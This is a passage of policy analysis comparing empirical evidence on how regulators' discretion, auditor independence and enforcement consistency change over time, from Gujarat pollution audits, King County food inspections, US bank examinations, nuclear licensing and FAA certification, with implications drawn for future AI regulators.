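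The ratio comes from officials who were trying to find polluters, but a hostile regulator could use the same discretion to inspect the cleanest plants. Suppose a well-chosen inspection removes three units of pollution, a random one removes one, and a hostile official's inspections remove none. If hostile officials hold office for a share q of the time, discretion removes 3(1 − q) units per inspection on average, which beats random assignment as long as q is below two-thirds. In the spatial model, the coalition could tolerate hostile officials only 20% of the time. That limit is lower because hostile officials in the spatial model could rewrite the policy, whereas here they can only waste inspections.

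Random inspections also show what is happening at plants the regulator would choose not to inspect, so an outsider can check whether its choices still make sense. A law could leave most inspections to officials' judgement and reserve a small random share for this purpose.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also required audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool, so the auditors no longer depended on the plants for work or money.

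*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* found that auditors under the normal system systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. Independent auditors reported more truthfully. In a report for 3ie, an organisation that supported the evaluation, Duflo and colleagues wrote that independent audits also prompted firms to cut their pollution. The cut in pollution matters more for a safety law, since honest reports would be of little use if companies could ignore them.

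The experiment changed both who picked the auditor and who paid, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. That makes it harder to predict the effect of cheaper reforms, such as Illinois's ban on audit fees that depend on the result. The ban removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client.

Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Many firms can sample the gas from a chimney, but if only four can competently test an advanced AI system, and two of them do other work for its developer, a lottery offers little independence. Someone also has to run the common pool of auditors. A later official who disliked the law could underfund the pool or admit weak auditors to it, and the audits would then be bad even though they were assigned at random.

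### Two inspectors in one kitchen

The health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, inspects about 11,000 food businesses. Its inspectors apply the same code but usually work alone. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) randomly assigned half of the inspectors to more than four months of peer review. One day a week, pairs visited restaurants together, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The department used the results to find confusing parts of the code and write guidance on them.

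The food inspectors disagreed on 60% of the joint visits, although they saw the same kitchen at the same time. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that inspectors cited major items of the code differently even when they agreed on the food risks. Proportionality clauses leave room for disagreement about the size of a risk, but agreeing on that size would not have been enough to make these inspectors consistent.

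Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone.

A rise in citations does not prove that the food became safer or that the stricter inspectors had been right. Peer review might spread strictness as easily as accuracy. The large number of inspections can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Ho randomised inspectors rather than individual inspections, and hundreds of visits by one person mostly reflect that person's habits. King County has since made peer review permanent, but holds it monthly or bimonthly. The trial's sessions were weekly, so the effects may be smaller at the lower frequency. Ho and Elias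 also acknowledge that substantial variation between inspectors remained after the trial.

The same department later tested a reform that had the opposite effect, requiring restaurants to display a rating based on their inspections. It introduced the ratings in phases so that researchers could measure the results. Independent contractors visited restaurants and recorded unsafe practices without reporting them to the owners. After eighteen months, Ho and Elias found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or the unsafe practices. But the department's own inspectors cited fewer critical violations. They had apparently become more lenient once a citation could lower a restaurant's public rating.

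Lawmakers often add publicity to a law to prevent lax enforcement, but here it seems to have made enforcement laxer. An AI regulator might become laxer too if every adverse finding made headlines or moved a company's share price. If so, a law could reduce the pressure by having one group of officials record the facts and another decide the penalty, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

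Peer review has also had a harder test, on questions closer to the scientific judgements that AI regulators make. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a randomised experiment at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventions are new enough to deserve a patent. According to its abstract, 336 prominent scientists agreed over three years to comment on applications, and the research team edited and submitted their comments. The comments affected what examiners did, but the effects were weaker and the costs higher than advocates had expected. Unlike the King County inspectors, who argued face to face about something both had just seen, the scientists sent written advice to examiners who had their own workload and procedures, much as an independent scientific panel would advise an AI regulator.

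### From kitchens and factories to AI developers

An AI regulator's consistency is very hard to measure with few cases, and the drafters of the EU's safety code had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Suppose pairs of officials independently assess fifteen safety reports in a year and disagree about nine. The disagreement rate is 60%, as in King County, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. To reliably detect that training had cut disagreement from 60% to 40%, the regulator would need roughly 95 paired assessments before the training and another 95 afterwards. At fifteen a year, that would take more than twelve years, by which time the technology and the staff would have changed.

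With only fifteen reports a year, a regulator could have two teams read each one separately and record their conclusions before they talk, whereas double-checking every restaurant in Seattle would be very expensive. The regulator would catch individual mistakes this way, even if it never collected enough data to prove that the practice worked.

The lesson about targeting also needs adapting for AI. There are so few companies that a regulator can visit them all, so it mainly has to choose which models and dangers to examine closely. The Gujarat officials chose well because they could apparently recognise dirty plants from experience. No regulator has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so its judgement about where to look may be less valuable than the factor of three suggests. If so, choosing a share of tests at random would be more useful.

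The Gujarat researchers could tell that auditors were wrong because a plant's emissions can be measured again by someone else. Two competent teams testing whether a model helps with weapons research may use different prompts and tools, and disagree about what counts as help. An auditor could therefore bias a conclusion in the client's favour without reporting a false number. The finding that auditors favour whoever hires them probably applies to AI audits too, and vague standards may strengthen that bias, but it would be harder to expose. Requiring auditors to keep their test materials would make this somewhat easier, because a second team could repeat the work.

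None of these experiments lasted long enough for one generation of officials to replace another. The peer-review trial in King County took about four months, the audit experiment two years and the patent experiment three. The inspectors in King County were colleagues with the same managers, and discussion made their judgments more alike. Peer review can therefore reduce differences among officials who work at the same time. It does much less to reduce their average bias, which is a separate quantity in the spatial model, and everyone in an office can become lenient while still agreeing perfectly with one another.

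Regulators could run a longer experiment. The rating trial went ahead despite substantial practical and political constraints (Handan-Nader 2020), so agencies can sometimes build research into their ordinary work. An AI regulator might keep a set of its early case files and have each new cohort of officials decide them without seeing the original outcomes. If officials in 2040 cleared companies that officials in 2028 had penalised on the same facts, the regulator would have direct evidence that its reading of the law had changed. It would still have to find out why, because the later officials might know more about which risks were real.

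## Different officials under the same rules: statistical comparisons

American bank examinations provide a longer comparison of officials than the experiments in Gujarat and King County. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state officials have taken turns examining the same banks under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) uses fifteen years of these examinations to measure how much the two groups differ.

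### How the rotation works

An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. To spare banks two examinations in the same year, the Riegle Act of 1994 allowed state examinations to replace federal ones. State and federal examiners now take turns, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks.

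Examiners review the bank's loans, meet its managers and give it a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether the bank may merge or open branches.

Banks choose their charters, so weak banks may seek out lenient supervisors. In a simple comparison of ratings, the officials' habits would then be hard to separate from the banks' health. Most comparisons of officials have this kind of problem, but the rotation avoids it because supervisors take turns on a fixed schedule. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare each bank's ratings under one supervisor with its ratings under the other.

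The main sample covers 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. It includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because the rotation stops for troubled banks (also noted in discussion slides from Columbia SIPA, 2026). Most of the banks were small. The results therefore show how officials decide whether to raise the first alarm about a small bank that looks healthy, not how they handle a crisis.

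### What the two sides did

Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state ratings of the same bank, about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. The table shows how many examinations changed a rating.

| Change in rating | Federal supervisor in the lead | State supervisor in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Any downgrade | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrade to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
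| Upgrade | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Federal and state supervisors both usually left a bank's rating unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues say federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, but the counts give a ratio of about 1.6 overall, with 2.7 for the Fed and 1.5 for the FDIC. If each side led half the examinations, federal officials downgraded the bank in about 16% of theirs and state officials in about 10%.

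The gap was largest for the management component (0.119 points), where examiners have the most discretion, and smallest for liquidity (0.057). But the two sides also differed by 0.074 points on capital, which banks report in figures, so numerical data seems to reduce officials' disagreements but not eliminate them.

Alternation may itself have softened supervision. When examiners who had both examined a bank every year began taking turns, the bank's ratings improved by about 0.08 points relative to similar federally chartered institutions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a strict supervisor has less influence when a lenient one conducts every other examination. This assumes that the stricter view prevailed when the two examined the bank together.

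### Why state supervisors were more lenient

The paper tests three explanations, which it calls control, confusion and corruption.

"Control" means that state officials are lenient with banks to protect local jobs and lending. The evidence for this is the strongest of the three. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation above average, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% larger. Slower growth in house prices also widened the gap. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state officials become more lenient when the local economy is weak. But the estimate measures only the gap, so federal examiners may instead have become stricter in hard times.

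"Confusion" means that state officials lack the skill or resources to spot trouble. States with more experienced examiners had smaller gaps. So did states that spent more of their budgets on training, though that result is statistically weak. The number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference.

"Corruption" includes bribery, capture by the industry and the "revolving door", where officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. State leniency was unrelated to convictions of public officials or to rankings of government integrity. Agarwal and colleagues collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and found that examiners in lenient states were less likely to move to financial firms, the opposite of what the revolving-door theory predicts. But they also treat such moves as a sign of ability, and one measure cannot separate the two effects if the revolving door raises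 leniency and ability lowers it. The paper therefore finds no support for corruption as an explanation, but does not rule it out.

The control explanation also matters for the American state AI laws. An elected attorney general whose voters work for AI companies would have a similar reason to be lenient, especially in a recession.

### The state supervisors' reply

The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), criticized an earlier version of the paper in a letter to the researchers. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had written in its abstract that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences, a claim CSBS called an unsupported insult. Rehm reported in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that one of the researchers, Amit Seru, conceded he had no conclusive evidence that states went easy on banks to protect their fee income. The 2013 version dropped the claim, so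 the critics were right on that point.

Their main objection to the method was that state and federal examiners do not really work separately. According to CSBS, they share information, attend many of the same examinations and discuss ratings, especially before a downgrade. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, similarly told Rehm that alternation is essentially a matter of who signs the report and talks to the banker.

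If the officials influence one another, their ratings should converge, and the measured gap understates how much they would differ if they worked independently. But coordination could also exaggerate the gap. If both sides agree that a bank is getting worse but prefer the federal agency to sign the downgrade, their shared judgement would appear in the data as a federal one. The results hold when the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where formal joint examinations are the norm, are excluded, but excluding them does not address informal coordination.

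CSBS also pointed out that a bank's condition can change between visits. This objection is weaker, because when visits follow a fixed schedule, a bank is as likely to deteriorate before a state visit as before a federal one. Another objection was that the earlier version showed the FDIC both upgrading and downgrading banks more often than the states did. In the 2013 counts, the states made 54% of the upgrades at those banks, so the result for upgrades seems to depend on how the researchers built their sample. The result for downgrades held after the revision.

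The letter's most important objection is that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct. State officials may know local conditions better, and they can press a bank to fix a problem without downgrading it. CSBS added that federal officials had been lenient themselves. None of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in the 2008 crisis ever received "problem bank" status. In November 2008, the FDIC's chair asked why another federal agency still rated Citigroup's liquidity at 3 when that agency was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks. Each side may be lenient where it fears the consequences of being strict, with state officials worrying more about local jobs and federal officials more about the collapse of a giant bank.

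### Did leniency do harm?

Agarwal and colleagues compared the gap in ratings with what happened to the banks to check whether state leniency was costly. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks repaid less of their 2008 bailout money, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were about 40% more likely to become "problem banks" later, even after adjusting for their average past rating.

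That last result is partly circular because supervisors' ratings are used for both the prediction and the outcome: a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5. The comparisons between states rely less on ratings, but states differ in many other ways. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot simply read these patterns as cause and effect. They add that the ideal number of problem banks is above zero, since banks have to take some risks.

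Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, a working paper, provide better evidence on causes. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis. Overstretched supervisors then concentrated on the banks they had already identified as troubled, so this accident of timing affected how strictly they treated a bank for the rest of the crisis. The effects differ for inspections, penalties and outcomes:

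- **Inspections.** The rotation fixes how often routine examinations take place, so the difference between the two sides starts with their judgement. Examinations became more than twice as frequent and more than twice as long in the run-up to a failure, but mostly because officials could see the bank was in trouble.
- **Penalties.** Stricter supervision led to more enforcement actions. Banks also paid out much less in dividends.
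- **Outcomes.** Strictly supervised banks admitted more of their losses. Their chance of failing during the crisis rose by 3.2 percentage points, against an average of 3.4%, and officials closed failing banks about a year sooner. Each failure cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23%. But the banks also lent less and cut staff and branches.

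Extra inspections did little to improve compliance in Gujarat, but here stricter judgement changed what happened to banks, even though the number of routine visits was the same to begin with.

Strict supervision can reduce the cost of each bank failure but raise the total cost if more banks fail. Suppose that all banks are the same size, that 3.4% fail under lenient supervision, and that each failure costs the insurance fund 23% of the bank's assets. The fund then loses about $7.80 for every $1,000 of bank assets. If strict supervision raises the failure rate to 6.6% and lowers the loss per failure to 14%, the fund loses about $9.20. Strict supervision could still be cheaper in the long run if some banks that lenient supervisors kept open failed later at greater cost.

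### Differences within one agency

Officials in the same agency differ too. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found that bank examiners' ratings differ substantially from those an algorithm would give, and that knowing who the examiner is helps predict the rating. A later version, *Weighted Noise* (2024), reports that a tougher examiner causes a bank to raise capital and cut lending for years. Banks may also lend less in advance because they cannot predict how strict the next examiner will be.

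The examiners' discretion was still useful, because their ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model that used only hard data. But too much discretion added noise without information, and moderate limits on how examiners weighted the subjective components improved the predictions. This evidence from real officials fits the formal models' case for bounded discretion.

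### What happens when the government changes

State and federal supervisors have different employers, but they do not represent an old and a new government. The rotation study covers parts of three presidencies but reveals little about how each president affected supervision, because it compares ratings within the same quarter, which removes any change common to all ratings. For example, if a new president made every examiner more lenient by the same amount, the gap between federal and state ratings would stay the same.

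Coalitional drift is generally difficult to measure because a change of national government affects every company under a national agency at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The economy and the technology may also change in the same months.

The closure of an agency is closer to a change of senior officials. In 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised savings banks, was merged into another federal regulator. Granja and Leuz (2024), as summarised by Correia and colleagues, used the closure to study the effects of supervision. They found that supervision can push banks to correct weaknesses in their management and lending, after which they lend more. Strict supervision during the 2008 crisis reduced lending, so new officials may change outcomes in different directions depending on when they arrive.

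The American AI laws may eventually allow a cleaner comparison. A large developer may have to comply with similar laws in California, New York and Illinois, so three attorneys general could judge its conduct at the same time, without the gap of a year or more between bank examinations. Because their elections and retirements will fall on different dates, one state's attorney general may change while the others stay. With so few companies, though, the differences would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance. One state's lawsuit might also persuade the other two that they need not sue.

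### Which official is faithful to the law?

Without some outside standard, none of these comparisons can show which official applied the rules as intended. If a state examiner rates a bank 2 and a federal examiner rates it 3, either could be right, or both could be wrong and the correct rating could be 4.

Later events are an imperfect standard for judging supervisors. A strict supervisor may prevent the failure that would have shown the strictness was justified, or close a bank that would have recovered. The standard also depends on the law's purpose. Early closure looks faithful if banking law exists to protect the insurance fund, but some leniency may be faithful too if the law is also meant to keep credit available in a recession. Correia and colleagues accept that temporary leniency can be the best policy in a crisis.

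AI catastrophes will be much rarer than bank failures, so they will provide even less evidence about officials' judgement. Differences in how two officials apply the same AI rules would still be worth investigating, because they would show that the text permits both approaches and how much enforcement could change if one official replaced the other.

### How long the text survives

Legislators may also change a law or end a programme themselves. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant American laws last before Congress amends them. Laws passed by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer than laws passed by diverse ones. Divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate at enactment affected the chance of amendment. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself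 also affected it.

Programmes are also less permanent than people often assume. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in a Niskanen Center interview that they estimated a 4% to 5% chance of a programme being substantially changed or ended in each year of its first decade. At that rate, between 34% and 40% of programmes would be substantially changed or ended within ten years. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports a spike in terminations in the first year of the Reagan administration.

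*Political Learning from Rare Events* studied American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that, contrary to an old theory, the risk of termination does not simply fall as an agency ages. The paper's explanation is that politicians need time to learn about an agency before they decide to close it. An AI regulator that survives its first few years may therefore face its highest risk of termination later.

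How legislators make a law also seems to affect how long it lasts. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation on 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, found that the most durable provisions received long deliberation, usually went through several committees and did not pass in the last moments of a session. They also tended to cover subjects Congress had experience with, and few legislatures yet have experience with AI. Survival also depended on later changes in party control. The dissertation's subtitle credits compromise with creating laws that last, which seems at odds with Maltzman and Shipan's finding about diverse coalitions. Careful bargaining may make individual provisions more durable, while wide disagreement leaves more people who want to reopen the law.

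A law's text can survive when its purpose does not, and a change to the text may serve that purpose by strengthening the law or repairing a failing proxy. Maltzman and Shipan's measure counts both strengthening and weakening as changes. The 1996 telecommunications definitions would count as durable, although the Federal Communications Commission reversed their effect on broadband three times.

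## Nuclear, aviation and environmental regulation over decades

The study of bank examiners covers fifteen years, but American regulation of nuclear power, aircraft design and environmental review has lasted between fifty and seventy-odd years, long enough for several generations of officials to apply much the same statutory words. Nuclear officials grew much stricter and are now loosening their rules. Aviation officials passed more and more of their work to manufacturers, until two crashes led Congress to step in. Judges turned a short law on environmental review into a demanding one, and Congress and the Supreme Court have since cut it back.

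### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes the law less to a need for electricity than to fear of losing the lead in civilian reactors to Britain or the Soviet Union. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from radiation. The Act required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define the term.

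The AEC's first officials read that standard with the industry's growth in mind. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it could develop. In 1956 the AEC let a group of power companies start building a fast breeder, a new type of reactor, on Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Three labour unions sued, arguing that the AEC could hardly refuse an operating licence once the companies had spent so much on the plant. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court let the AEC postpone its definitive finding of adequate protection until the plant was ready to run. The Court would not assume that the agency would exceed its powers.

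In writing the rules for early reactors, officials had relied on the containment building to hold in the radiation even if the core melted. But reactors grew, and in 1967 an expert group concluded that a large reactor's containment might fail in such an accident, so the public's safety now depended on the emergency cooling system. Researchers tested that system in 1970 and 1971 on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had let out the original coolant. The model differed a great deal from a real reactor, so the result was worrying but hardly conclusive. Atomic Energy Commission officials tried to keep it from the public and even from their oversight committee in Congress, and they rushed out interim requirements so that licensing could continue. They had also diverted money from research on this problem to the breeder reactor.

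The coalition behind the 1954 bargain partly wanted rapid growth, and the same oversight committee was pressing the AEC to license plants faster. So although this looks like bureaucratic drift, AEC officials were serving one half of the bargain at the expense of the other. The European Commission has a similar dual role today, since it promotes the use of AI and supervises the most capable models.

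The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) changed its practice before the statute changed. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory it funded claimed that the permitted dose of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if every American received it. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought the real risk was far smaller. In 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed design goals that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. Most plants could meet tighter limits, because in 1968 they had released less than 3% of what the old limits allowed. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that the AEC would stop fighting their battles and act as "a referee serving the public interest".

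Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate agency. Critics of the AEC wanted the split because they thought one body could not both promote an industry and police it. President Nixon had asked for a new agency during the energy crisis, presumably to speed up licensing. People with nearly opposite hopes therefore supported the same reform.

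In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misjudged the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. It did so under the same legal standard, "adequate protection", that Congress had set in 1954.

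### A cost test for new demands

Backfitting means ordering safety changes at a nuclear plant that already has a licence. Under the first backfit rule, of 1970, officials could demand changes that gave "substantial, additional protection" if public safety required them. By the mid-1980s people on every side disliked this rule. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that it had not made officials look systematically at older plants. The head of the NRC's reform group said backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported disagreement even over what counted as a backfit.

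In 1985 the NRC added a cost test. It would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased safety and the benefit justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, without considering cost when it decides what that requires or when it enforces it. The NRC may also demand more than adequate protection, and there it can weigh costs as it likes. The words of the Act did not settle the matter, so the judges relied on its history and its focus on safety. They struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had said it would weigh costs before redefining adequate protection. They also suspected that the rule's drafters had made it vague deliberately. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988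 to follow the ruling, and the same court upheld it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989).

Under this structure, much depends on how officials classify a measure. Suppose an upgrade would cost each plant $30 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. Every plant must install it if the commissioners think adequate protection requires it, but the cost test rules it out if they think it goes beyond adequate protection. UCS asked the court to require objective criteria for making this distinction, but the judges upheld the rule without them.

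In 2019 the NRC's five commissioners applied the same standard, "adequate protection", and disagreed about what it required. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC had made American plants recalculate their flood and earthquake risks. A new rule was going to require plants to prepare emergency equipment for the recalculated hazards. The commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two, because the majority did not think adequate protection demanded it.

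The backfit rule is also one-sided. Officials must justify the cost of a stricter demand, but the rule has no matching test for relaxing one. This is the reverse of an anti-backsliding clause, which restricts relaxation. The rule also lacks the stated bias towards safety of Britain's gross-disproportion test. Under the procedures the NRC adopted in 1986, companies could appeal at every stage of a backfit decision, while the public had no chance to comment. A coalition worried about overreach would like these arrangements, but one worried about neglect would want the burden of justification reversed, at least for measures near the boundary between the two tiers.

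### The turn since 2024

Large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, and President Biden signed it. One provision required the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the use and benefits of nuclear energy. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" regardless of the downsides. He ordered it to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, and to decide each application for a new reactor within 18 months. He also ordered it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

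The order's main evidence is that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. These figures do not show how much of the decline was the regulator's fault, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly in the 1970s than utilities had expected, and borrowing became expensive.

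By November 2026 the NRC had finished part of the rewrite. In March it finalised Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type, about 21 months before Congress's deadline, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). In the order's first year the NRC issued the first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor. In October it let applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department projects. A rule published on 3 November set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, though the NRC withdrew a plan to limit who could appear without a lawyer, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports.

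The largest piece was still a proposal, 553 pages long, that combined 17 measures on how companies license, site and run reactors. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. That would be after the president's deadline.

The NRC resisted President Trump on one important point, the model behind its radiation rules. This linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The rules also require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they already meet the legal limits. Trump called both the model and the requirement flawed and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement but keep the model, because it found no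 scientific support for a threshold below which radiation is safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) suggests that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion in a review that ended in 2021.

Both sides objected. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, accused the agency of only pretending to loosen its rules and noted that, by the NRC's own estimate, the industry would save just $9.53 million a year. In *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Daily Record, Edwin Lyman of UCS complained that workers and the public could receive more radiation so that companies could save money. Nieh expected little change at existing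 plants, which fits the small savings. He thought the rule would matter more to companies choosing shielding and materials for new reactors, so any effect on doses could take many years to appear.

Some less prominent changes may matter more to later officials. On 17 November the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections. Under the rule, the committee will no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years, and it loses the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The commissioners can still ask it for advice. But this committee objected to the Lake Erie reactor in 1956 and first warned about melting cores ten years later, when the AEC's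 leaders had other priorities.

The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House budget plan would cut nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A future government that wanted stricter reviews could rewrite the rules in a year or two but would need much longer to replace that experience.

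This episode is coalitional drift if judged by the 1974 law, which took the job of promoting nuclear energy away from the safety regulator, but partly a return to the original bargain if judged by the 1954 Act. A later Congress also changed the NRC's mission through ordinary legislation, the ADVANCE Act, and the president then read that change very broadly. All three laws are in force, and an official can find support in them for quite different policies.

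### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Since 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to check that aircraft designs meet safety standards before airlines can fly the aircraft. Congress let it delegate tests and inspections to qualified people outside government, since the government could never employ enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. For decades the FAA chose individual engineers employed by the manufacturers for this work, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists.

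A 2005 regulation created Organization Designation Authorization, a system in which the FAA stopped choosing individual engineers and instead approved a whole company unit, whose engineers the company picked and managed. Boeing's unit began work in 2009. Congress encouraged the trend with the FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on 5 October 2018 and required the agency to set goals for making full use of delegation.

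Twenty-four days later a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. On both flights a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers responsible for assessing it did not fully understand the change.

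The official inquiries differed over how far to blame delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. The majority staff of the House transportation committee went further in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House report, at least four of the delegated engineers knew of this and none told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

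A committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been much milder in January 2020. It found the certification system effective overall and recommended improving delegation, not abandoning it. These findings can be reconciled, because a company's engineers may check thousands of routine items well, but MCAS was a new and critical feature on which Boeing's commercial interests conflicted sharply with the FAA's duty. Like the Gujarat auditors, Boeing's engineers were paid by the company they were checking.

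Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer a company appoints to its unit, which partly restores the older arrangement. Companies may not interfere with these engineers and must disclose more information about critical systems. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it checks the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

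The results so far are mixed. An expert panel that Congress set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced interference, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing failure, while the 2020 Act dealt mainly with design approval. But the manufacturing and design failures involved the same company and the same regulator, so it is hard to call the reform a success.

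Congress itself soon softened one provision of the Act, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alert system. When two remaining versions of the 737 MAX were about to miss that date, Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes. The FAA has also eased its oversight. It took over the final airworthiness check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, then let Boeing resume some of those checks in September 2025.

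The FAA's original problem will be more severe for AI regulators, because developers employ most of the people who understand the models. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose auditors from outside the company, but the state lacks the power the FAA regained in 2020 to approve or reject the individuals who do the work.

### Environmental review from a few pages to thousands

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in December 1969 to make federal agencies consider the environment before they act. The Act is only a few pages long. It requires an agency to prepare a "detailed statement" of the effects and alternatives for any major action that would significantly affect the environment. It does not forbid harmful projects, and it originally set no limit on how long the statement or the process could be.

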